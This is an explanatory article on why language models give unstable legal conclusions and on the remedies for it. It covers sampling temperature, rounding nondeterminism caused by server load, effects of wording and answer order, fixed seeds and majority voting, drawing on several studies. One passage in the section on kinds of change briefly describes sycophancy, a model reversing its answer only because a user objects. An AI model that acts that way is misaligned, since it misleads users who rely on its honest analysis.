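# Techniques for making language-model legal conclusions more stable

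## What makes a language model's legal conclusion change?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Lawyers use them for research and for drafting briefs, and a few judges have begun to consult them. In two concurring opinions in 2024, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained", the terms at issue in the two cases. Most lawyers and judges who use these models assume that the models, like other software, return the same output whenever they receive the same input.

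A language model given the same dispute twice, in identical words, may find for one party the first time and the other the second. It may also switch sides when someone rewords the question, lists the parties in a different order or objects to the answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares this behaviour with that of Judge James Shull, whom the Supreme Court of Virginia removed from the bench after he settled a child-custody case by tossing a coin.

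Researchers and engineers have proposed several ways to make a model's legal conclusions more stable. These include trying to remove randomness from the software, asking the same question many times and keeping the most common conclusion, combining several models, prescribing the steps of legal reasoning, putting the statutes and cases in the prompt, and training the model further for consistency. Each remedy addresses only some of the causes of change, so it helps to start with the causes.

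### How chance enters an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each one, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. A legal analysis of several hundred words takes at least several hundred draws, and each draw depends on all the tokens before it.

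Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is

p(token) = exp(z / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "satisfied" a probability of 60% and "violated" 40%. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give about 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the choice is no longer random.

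Temperature can only spread out or sharpen a preference that the model already has. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a comparison of how people and a model interpret small words such as "only", ran its model at temperature 1.0 and still got identical responses throughout some conditions, because nearly all the probability was on one response. Chance therefore matters most when two continuations have similar probabilities. The paper also cautions against treating many runs of one model as a survey of many people. Twenty calls show the noise around one model's judgment rather than the range of readings that twenty lawyers would bring.

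### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

In practice, identical calls at temperature 0 still produce different texts because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 is rounded to 1,250. This rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions, so a different order can shift a score slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one scores higher.

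*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order in which the software adds numbers to server load. A provider's server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Users can't see or control the other traffic, so the variation looks random to them. A common explanation is that the many parallel cores of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. The article rejects this explanation for ordinary use of a model, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result a thousand times in a row, even with parallel cores.

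Thinking Machines tested this by sending 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. The requests produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. When the engineers substituted software that adds in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is good evidence that they had found the cause, at least for this model on their servers. Nobody outside the company can check this for a commercial model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only list possible causes, such as small hardware differences between the servers that handle successive calls.

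A model can word its answer differently without changing its conclusion. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the small model GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0, but the outputs shared most of their words, and the measure does not show whether any answer reversed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when a model grades other models' work, its verdicts do sometimes flip at temperature 0. In a legal analysis, the effect of a change in wording depends on where it occurs. A different adjective in the statement of facts will usually do no harm, but a different word where the analysis applies the decisive test can lead the rest of the analysis to the opposite conclusion.

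### Four kinds of change

Variation between identical runs is only one of four kinds of change, and remedies for one may do nothing for another.

- Between identical runs, nothing in the input differs. The causes are random sampling and the arithmetic just described.
- Between wordings or formats, the facts and the legal question stay the same while the phrasing, the layout or the form of the requested answer differs.
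- With order, the parties or the answer options swap places and everything else stays put.
- Under user pressure, the model has already answered and the user objects or makes a preference known. If the objection contains a missed statute, a new conclusion may be right. If it contains only displeasure, a change is sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user without a good reason.

A fully deterministic system would always return the same answer to the same text, but it could still return opposite answers to two paraphrases of that text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* measures both run-to-run variation and the effect of changing the prompt. At temperature 0, altering the prompts raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. These were general prompts and small, older models, but rewording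 would be expected to have the larger effect, because it changes the numbers the model works from at every step, while a change of batch only disturbs the rounding.

Two measures keep these effects apart. Stability describes repeated answers to one identical question:

stability = (number of answers giving the most common conclusion) ÷ (number of answers).

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme illustrate instability with a question on which 20 identical calls give 14 answers for party 2 and 6 for party 1. Stability is the share of calls that give the more common answer, which here is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. With only two possible winners, it cannot fall below 50%. The question is useful for judging the remedies because the model's answer is neither settled nor a coin toss. If the model's true rate of answering for party 2 is 70%, two lawyers who each ask once have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of receiving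 opposite conclusions. But 20 calls are a small sample, and a 14-to-6 split is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

The flip rate compares two conditions, such as two wordings:

flip rate between A and B = (number of questions whose conclusion differs between A and B) ÷ (number of questions).

A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing which answers were compared, and studies define the term differently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answer to the original wording with its most common answer across paraphrases. They separately calculate the share of initially correct answers that become wrong and the share of initially incorrect answers that become right. Other studies report how widely a model's probabilities vary when the wording changes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticises the use of this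 measure in Jonathan Choi's 2025 study of contract interpretation, which put 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios to language models. It argues that a court would care about how often the verdict reverses, not how widely the probabilities vary. The objection is sound, because a fall from 95% to 75% in favour of coverage leaves the insured person covered, while a much smaller fall from 51% to 49% reverses the outcome.

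Average accuracy is an even worse guide to flips. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models carefully checked paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, using deterministic settings. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because nearly as many questions went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Yet for up to 23% of questions, a model was right on the original wording and wrong on most wordings, or the reverse. A legal product could therefore get the same score on an accuracy test every year while individual clients received different advice.

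A stable conclusion can also be wrong. A model that picks the losing party in 20 runs out of 20 is 100% stable and wrong every time. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which argues against using language models to interpret legal texts, James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein distinguish a reliability gap, where outputs are inconsistent or hard to reproduce, from an epistemic gap, where the output may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Closing the reliability gap does not close the epistemic gap.

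### Cases that divided the judges

The fullest evidence on identical runs in law comes from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who built their questions from decisions of the US federal courts of appeals. These courts usually sit in panels of three, and the researchers kept only cases in which one judge dissented. Such cases tend to be hard, and each has a well-written opinion for each side. The researchers excluded very short decisions, which often depend on simple points of procedure; very long ones, which are hard to summarize; and disputes under state law, which varies from state to state.

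OpenAI's o1 model then condensed 500 decisions into five paragraphs each, with three paragraphs of facts and one of the strongest arguments for each side. Its instructions were to argue both sides with equal strength, give no hint of the outcome and change the names, because the models under test had almost certainly been trained on the original opinions. The questions averaged 665 words, and each ended by asking which party should prevail.

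GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each answered every question 20 times, at temperature 0 and with the other available settings as deterministic as possible, for a total of 10,000 calls to each model. The models were prompted to reason step by step, and a follow-up call extracted the name of the winner. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 conclusions were not all the same. The court's actual decision counted as the correct answer.

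| Model | Unstable questions | Answers agreeing with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |
| o1, at temperature 1.0 | 14 of 50 (28%) | no figure |

Gemini's 50.4% includes questions on which only one or two of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Such questions made up a disproportionate share of the unstable ones for both Gemini and GPT-4o. The true share of questions with some instability is probably higher than the share in the table, because 20 calls can miss rare reversals. If a model gives the minority conclusion once in a hundred calls on average, there is an 82% chance that all 20 answers will agree.

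The o1 result suggests that temperature alone does not explain instability. OpenAI fixed o1's temperature at 1.0, which should make its answers vary more, yet o1 was unstable on a smaller share of questions than GPT-4o at temperature 0. The sample was only 50 questions, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put the probability that the two models share the same underlying rate at only 4%. They suggest that o1's longer reasoning may make its results more consistent, or that OpenAI may run it on its servers in a more stable way, but they could not tell which.

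The difficulty of the questions also explains little of the instability. All 500 had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude gave the same answer every time on nine in ten of them. All three main models were unstable on only 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated. The correlations between the models' stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Gemini was less stable on longer questions, but length had no detectable effect on the other two models. Most of the instability seems specific to each model, so when one model changes its answer to a question, that is weak evidence that the law is unclear.

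A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on one question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments and interests. Reviewing a single answer would therefore not have exposed the instability.

For example, one of the 24 questions comes from *Lanphere & Urbaniak v. State of Colorado*, a 1994 federal appeals decision. A Colorado statute closed certain criminal justice records to anyone who planned to use them for direct solicitation. The records held the names and addresses of people facing traffic and alcohol charges. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme had been using them to send advertising. They refused to sign a statement promising not to solicit, lost their access, and sued under the First and Fourteenth Amendments.

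The summary's arguments for the state are that the Constitution gives no general right to government-held information (*Houchins v. KQED*), that people accused but not convicted have a privacy interest, and that the statute targets only intrusive solicitation. Its arguments against the state are that criminal proceedings have a long tradition of openness, that precedents such as *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* protect advertising by lawyers, and that accused people may benefit from hearing early about lawyers and treatment.

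The conclusion then depends largely on one test from the law of commercial speech, which requires that the restriction be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. The test does not define how much is necessary. An analysis that gives weight to privacy can conclude that the restriction passes because the statute leaves the records open for other uses. One that gives weight to the free flow of information can conclude that it fails because the state could have restrained abusive mailings and left the records open. The three models found the test satisfied whenever they upheld the restriction and violated whenever they ruled for the advertisers. Over 20 calls each, GPT-4o divided 12 to 8, Claude 11 to 9 and Gemini 10 to 10. The reasoning up to that point leaves two continuations almost equally likely, so a tiny numerical difference can determine which one the model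 produces. An outside observer cannot verify whether rounding did so in these particular runs.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe GPT-4o and Claude as agreeing with the court slightly more often than chance and Gemini as agreeing less often, with margins of error of about one point. Those margins treat all 10,000 calls as independent, but the 20 calls on each question largely repeat each other. A margin of around four points is more realistic, and it makes all three results compatible with guessing. Low agreement is understandable on cases where the judges themselves split, but the figures do show that stability is weak evidence of correctness. Claude's answers opposed the court in about 4,700 of 10,000 calls. Even if those included nearly every answer on its 53 unstable questions, Claude named the losing party in all 20 calls on at least 185 other questions.

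The models also agreed with one another far more than with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude agreed 79% of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 72%, and Claude and Gemini 70%. Similar training may lead them to similar answers, or o1's summaries may have tilted some questions toward one side, whereas the judges had the full record and briefs. If either explanation is right, a second model's agreement is weaker support for a legal conclusion than it appears.

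### Rewording the question

The most systematic legal evidence on changes of format concerns ordinary meaning, the sense that a nonspecialist would give to the words of a contract or statute. US judges often rely on ordinary meaning, and some scholars have proposed using language models to find it, since the models were trained on so much ordinary English. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the proposal on 138 insurance scenarios for which an earlier study had collected the judgments of more than 1,300 people. In one scenario, a motorist's policy covers "car accessories", and the question is whether it covers accident damage to his car's GPS navigation system.

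The researchers worded the question about each scenario in nine ways without changing the facts. They asked "yes or no" and "no or yes", asked whether the person was covered and whether he was not covered, and asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was or was not covered. Two more forms offered coverage and no coverage as options A and B, in both orders. The 15 models were mostly open ones with little training beyond the basic stages, plus GPT-4. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" (or to the two options) as its first token instead of sampling answers, so random sampling could not account for the differences.

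Only 9 of 2,070 combinations of scenario and model produced the same judgment in all nine forms of the question. For the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points. The order of the options also had an effect. The judgment differed from the model's majority judgment 809 times when coverage was listed as option A, and 493 times when the options were swapped.

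Requiring agreement across all nine forms is a strict test, and some of the forms are convoluted. "Do you disagree that he is not covered?" would trip up many people. Part of the failure is probably due to trouble with negation and has little to do with law. Yet even without the four most troublesome forms, judgments were unanimous for only 33% of items. GPT-4 did much better than most models. Its answers to at least seven of the nine forms agreed in 125 of the 138 scenarios, though all nine agreed in only five. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a litigant can keep rephrasing the question until the model returns the desired reading.

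Some models gave consistent but worthless answers. When asked a plain yes-or-no question, three of the 15 models gave the same answer for all 138 scenarios. Two of these always answered "covered" regardless of the facts, which matched the human majority in 84 scenarios (61%). GPT-4 came closest to the human judgments, but it predicted the majority view only 83% of the time, even after the researchers had tuned the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" to the human data. It could also be confidently wrong. When paint leaked from a sculptor's cracked bathtub and damaged her walls, GPT-4 strongly favored coverage under a clause about water from an "internal source", but only 17% of people agreed.

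### What researchers have retested

Developers have since replaced the commercial models in both studies, and newer models may well behave differently. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 500-question test on 2026 models. *Silicon Formalism* (November 2026), a paper on AI judging, still relies on the 2025 figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 when it discusses instability. The questions and code are public, but the test can't be repeated exactly on many current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they don't let the user set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting a graduate economics exam, notes that Microsoft lists the setting as unsupported for such models and that OpenAI's service rejects requests that include it. A new test would resemble the small o1 experiment more than the main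 one. The rates of 10.6% to 50.4% show that the problem existed in leading models at temperature 0, but today's rates are unknown.

Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which Dawson Petersen and two co-authors partially retested the effects of question format. Petersen's team collected new human judgments on similar insurance scenarios and gave GPT-5 fewer variants of the question, with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still correlated poorly with ordinary people's judgments of what the words mean.

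Wording still matters for some current models. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, a 2026 study, took legal problems written in expert language from LegalBench, a standard test collection, and rewrote them as a calm layperson and then a distressed one might put them. Of three frontier models, at least one was almost unaffected, while others were more sensitive. The pattern also varied with the area of law.

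## Can the randomness be switched off?

There are five direct ways to make a model give the same answer to the same input: set the temperature to 0, fix the seed of the random draws, pin the model version, store the answers, or run software whose arithmetic does not depend on other users' requests. Each addresses a different cause of variation, and none controls how the answer changes when the input changes.

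### Temperature 0

Temperature 0 removes the random draw but leaves rounding differences caused by server load. *The Coin Flip Judge?* gives an idea of how much variation remains. Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini pick the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, in fields such as writing, coding and ethics. Each model judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The paper's "flip rate" is the share of trials that depart from the most common verdict, or 1 minus stability as defined above. Moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still varied on 7 of the 29 pairs, and on one of them its most common verdict appeared in only half the trials.

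Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers. But the protocol also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the changes may be order effects, which temperature 0 does not address. Ten trials also miss rare reversals that fifty would catch, so the temperature-0 figures probably overstate stability slightly.

The effect should have the same direction in law, because a model choosing between two parties generates its tokens in the same way, but its size may differ. None of the tasks was legal, and naming the better of two finished texts requires much less writing than several hundred words of analysis, where a near-tie can arise at any step. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test shows that legal answers still vary a lot at temperature 0, but they did not also run their three main models at temperature 1, so their data cannot show how much the setting helped.

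A newer model that doesn't support the temperature setting may ignore it without returning an error message. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 does this, so a request for temperature 0 has no effect. According to a user-compiled table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts the setting only with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning off to control the temperature may be a bad trade for a lawyer, since there are signs that longer reasoning itself makes conclusions steadier.

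### Seeds and pinned versions

Software computes a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose again that a model gives "satisfied" a probability of 60% and "violated" 40%. In the simplest scheme, the software takes the next number between 0 and 1 and writes "satisfied" if it is below 0.6. With a fixed seed, that number is the same on every run, so the token is too. A fixed seed therefore removes the randomness in sampling at any temperature. It does not remove the rounding differences, which can move the 0.6 boundary slightly and change the token if the number is close to it.

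OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, describes seeded outputs as "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration that produced it, and expects to change that configuration perhaps a few times a year. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses often vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match, and that they vary more when the user allows longer outputs. The second warning applies to legal analyses, which are long. The seed option may also be withdrawn. A developer's forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

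Pinning a dated version of a model protects the user from a slower kind of change, in which the provider replaces or adjusts the model behind a familiar name. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, a large test of models that grade other models' answers, caution that hosted models drift with the provider's updates, sometimes without notice. In a small legal pilot from November 2026, temperature-0 answers reversed between days. Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-5.1 version dated 13 November 2025 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months later, and many lawsuits last longer than that. A firm that downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely, but it would have to keep the hardware and software too. Thinking Machines point out that the same calculation may give different results on another graphics processor or another version of the software.

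### Storing the answer

The crudest way to make answers repeatable, and the most effective, is to save the system's first answer and return it whenever the same question comes in again. Sampling, rounding and new model versions can't change a saved answer. Norman and colleagues switched this storage off for their repeatability tests, since otherwise they would have been testing the retrieval of saved answers instead of the model's behaviour.

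If a store of saved answers matches questions by their exact text, adding a comma is enough to make the model produce a new answer, which may contradict the saved one. The store also keeps the model's first conclusion, even if the model reached it by chance, and that conclusion goes out of date when a legislature amends the statute.

### Software that ignores the other requests

The remaining cause is server load, and engineers can now remove its effect with software like that of Thinking Machines, though the model then runs more slowly. When the company timed its software on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models,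 that builds on this work.

Later systems try to reduce the slowdown in different ways. *CoRun* (2026), which measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for individual matrix multiplications, pads batches to standard shapes instead of rewriting every calculation. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each installation. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that many fast routines already give the same result in any batch, but the software picks a different routine, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Fixing the few values that determine this choice brought the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

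Xin and colleagues also found that load can change a model's conclusions, not just its wording. With the standard software, changing only the load changed the final answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). Answers to legal questions that divided a panel of judges would probably change more often, since more of those questions should involve near-ties. A firm running an open model on its own machines can already install software that prevents this, but a customer of a commercial service depends on the provider to do so.

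### Steadier calls, more dependence on wording

Suppose two models each favour party 2 in half of all their answers. One model's answer varies even when the wording of the question stays the same. The other always gives the same answer to a given wording, but half the wordings produce party 2. Telling them apart requires asking each wording several times, because a single answer per wording could have come from either model.

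Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, turn this idea into a measurement. For a question with two possible winners, let p be the probability of party 2 under one wording and m the average of p over all wordings. If two calls each use a wording picked at random, the chance that they disagree is

2m(1 − m) = average of 2p(1 − p) + average of 2(p − m)².

The average of 2p(1 − p) measures variation between calls with the same wording, and the average of 2(p − m)² measures dependence on wording. Feng and colleagues also test every wording with the answers in both orders, which lets them separate out the effect of answer order.

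With few calls, chance makes the effect of wording look larger than it is. Four calls may split 3 to 1 under one wording and 1 to 3 under another even if both have a true probability of one half. The researchers correct for this by counting how often distinct calls with the same wording agree. As a check, they gave a model identical inputs and treated them as different wordings. The uncorrected measure showed a dependence on wording of 0.041, although there could be none, and the corrected measure was about zero.

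They then tested two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on 40 pairs of answers with 48 wordings of the instructions, both orders and four calls each time. As in Yagubyan's experiment, the models were grading other models' work and not deciding legal disputes. These are the results for Qwen:

| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 0.354 | 0.006 |
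| Wording | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order of the answers | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Setting the temperature to 0 nearly eliminated the variation between calls, but dependence on wording rose almost fivefold. The changes were in the same direction but smaller for Gemma, and dependence on wording also rose for both models on 320 new items.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model sides with party 2 in 60% of calls with one wording and with party 1 in 60% of calls with another. At temperature 1, two calls with the same wording disagree 48% of the time, and choosing each call's wording at random raises this only to 50%. At temperature 0, the model always sides with the party it favoured more often with each wording, so calls with the same wording never disagree. Calls with randomly chosen wordings still disagree 50% of the time, entirely because of the wording. If the model had favoured the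 same party with both wordings, temperature 0 would have removed the disagreement instead, so the effect depends on the question.

Temperature 0 still made Qwen steadier overall. Single calls under different wordings agreed 71% of the time, up from 57%. But repeating the same prompt would not reveal the disagreement that remained. A law firm with one standard template would get the same answer every time and never learn that another firm's template produces the opposite answer.

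Repeatable answers can still depend on the order in which the options appear. In the tests at temperature 0, each group consisted of four calls to Qwen, two with the answers in each order. Its votes split 2 to 2 in 929 groups, and in 905 of those it picked whichever answer came first all four times. Norman and colleagues also found high repeatability alongside position bias in a survey of 21 models at temperature 0. The small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, yet one position won about 69% of its comparisons when each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, with one position winning about 62%. In a lawsuit, such a preference would reliably favour a party because of its place in the prompt.

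### Repeatable answers are not more often right

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open models whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles, and compared the verdicts with human labels. They tested ordinary sampled runs, a run with sampling switched off, and the majority verdict of three sampled runs. The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

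| Model | Average sampled run | No sampling | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, and none exceeded the ordinary spread between sampled runs. The safer reading is that perfect repeatability brought no gain in accuracy. Feng and colleagues' results also look inconclusive at first. In their groups of four votes, temperature 0 lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.9 points when ties counted as no answer and raised it by 8.0 points when a coin flip broke them, and both margins of error included zero. In a larger pooled sample, the gain with coin-flip tie-breaking was 2.9 points.

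Temperature 0 may not give the model's most probable conclusion, because it selects the most probable token at each step rather than the most probable outcome of the whole analysis. Suppose a model can open its analysis in four ways. An opening about privacy has a probability of 30% and always leads to a finding for party 1. The other three, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 20%, always lead to a finding for party 2. Sampled answers will favour party 2 70% of the time, but at temperature 0 the model will always take the privacy opening and find for party 1.

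### A divided question that looks settled

The main objection to switching the randomness off is that it hides the model's uncertainty. When 20 calls split 14 to 6, the user has a chance of noticing that the answer is not firm. Fixing the seed on fully deterministic software turns that split into 20 to 0. If the model picks party 2 in 70% of random draws, about three seeds in ten will produce party 1 every time, and the other seven will produce party 2 every time. Stability is 100% in either case, but only because the same draw has been repeated, and the record looks the same as it would for a question the model answers identically under every seed.

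Fixing the seed also invites abuse. An advocate who wants a finding for party 1 can try different seeds until one produces it, with an 83% chance of success within five attempts, and then submit that run, which anyone can reproduce.

Reproducibility has uses other than showing that an answer is firm. If an agency relies on a model's analysis, an auditor can rerun it to confirm that the stated model, prompt and settings produce the text in the file. A person appealing the decision can also delete one fact, such as her nationality, to see whether the conclusion changes. With deterministic software, the deletion is the only difference between the two runs, whereas with ordinary sampling a new conclusion might be due to chance. If the question is finely balanced, she should also try deleting some irrelevant facts, in case any small edit would have the same effect.

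Appeals do not strictly require reproducible decisions. Courts review human decisions on the record and the written reasons, without asking whether the judge would write the same opinion again. But a rerun is more useful for a model's decision than for a human one, because a judge can answer for the written reasons, while a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its conclusion.

An audit does not require a single fixed answer, either. Xin and colleagues recorded the seeds and used their deterministic software to reproduce sampled outputs exactly under different loads, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. A lawyer with this system could generate 20 answers from 20 seeds chosen in advance and disclose them all. If the answers split 14 to 6, the other side could reproduce that split.

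## Does asking many times and taking the majority answer help?

A lawyer who has 20 answers from 20 seeds can disclose how they split, but the client usually wants one conclusion. Majority voting produces one by asking the same model the same question several times and keeping the most common conclusion. Unlike setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to remove the randomness, voting keeps it and relies on the chance variations cancelling out.

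### How the method works

The method comes from Google researchers, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, who called it self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Sample several answers at a temperature above 0, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Set the reasoning aside, count the final conclusions and return the most common one.

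The idea was that a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer, while faulty reasoning tends to lead to different wrong answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 answers per question and compared the majority answer with the single answer the model gives when it picks the most probable token at every step, as at temperature 0. The accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on yes-or-no questions of common knowledge. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length, gave almost the same accuracy as counting votes equally. Without the length adjustment, weighting cut accuracy on the mathematics problems to 59.9%. The models tested are now several generations old.

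Voting can help when temperature 0 picks an unrepresentative answer. In the earlier example of a model with four possible openings, temperature 0 always leads to party 1, although 70% of sampled answers favour party 2. A majority vote of 21 samples would return party 2 about 97% of the time. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting as an estimate of the model's own distribution of answers. Taking more samples makes the winner more likely to be the model's most common conclusion, whether or not it is correct.

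To count votes, software must reduce each legal analysis to a label such as "party 1" or "party 2", since two analyses rarely match word for word. These labels can hide disagreement about the reasons. Suppose a claim needs both a contract and a breach. Of 21 answers, 7 find both, 7 find a contract but no breach, and 7 find a breach but no contract. The claimant loses the vote 14 to 7, even though 14 answers find a contract and 14 find a breach. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it also arises on panels of human judges. Whoever sets up the vote must choose whether to count overall conclusions or findings on each element.

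### The arithmetic of a 14-to-6 split

Let p be the probability that one call names party 2, and suppose that the calls are independent. For an odd number of answers n, the probability that the majority names party 2 is

P = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k answers name party 2. With p = 0.7 and three answers, the chance of three votes for party 2 is 0.343 and the chance of exactly two is 0.441, so party 2 wins 78% of votes.

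If two lawyers each ask the model many times and take the majority answer, they get opposite conclusions with probability 2P(1 − P). The table gives the results for the question that split 14 to 6, taking p as 0.7, and for a more evenly balanced question.

| Answers per vote | p = 0.7: party 2 wins | p = 0.7: two votes disagree | p = 0.52: party 2 wins | p = 0.52: two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
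| 1 | 70% | 42% | 52% | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% | 54% | 50% |
| 21 | 97% | 5% | 57% | 49% |

At p = 0.52, it would take about 2,400 answers per vote to bring disagreement down to 5%. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) uses the same binomial model and notes that votes settle more slowly the closer p is to one half. Voting therefore helps most on questions that were already fairly steady, and helps little on one like the Colorado records case, where all three models split almost evenly. The lawyer can't easily tell which kind of question she has, because a 14-to-6 split is compatible with a true rate just below one half.

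*The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan's study of models grading other models' work, reports that a single trial matched the verdict of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 trials and reaching 95% took 11, but borderline items needed more. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared pairs of 50-answer votes by GPT-4.1-mini on science and mathematics questions and found that the winning answer could still differ between the two votes. The votes came from different batches of runs, which may explain some of the differences.

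The formula also applies only if each call makes fresh random draws. On fully deterministic software, all 21 answers are the same at temperature 0 or when every call uses the same seed, so voting adds cost without changing the result.

### When the favoured answer is wrong

Now let p be the probability of the correct answer. If the court in the 14-to-6 case ruled for party 1, p is about 0.3. A single answer is then right 30% of the time, a majority vote of five answers 16% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 less than 3% of the time. Voting makes the conclusion just as stable as in the table above, but more likely to be wrong.

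When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) sets out this condition. If a model solves a mathematics problem correctly 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 15% and a large vote is nearly always right. In a dispute between two parties, every wrong answer is the same, so if the model is right 40% of the time, a large vote will usually be wrong. Some of the gain that Wang and colleagues found in arithmetic probably depends on scattered mistakes and would not carry over to deciding who wins a lawsuit.

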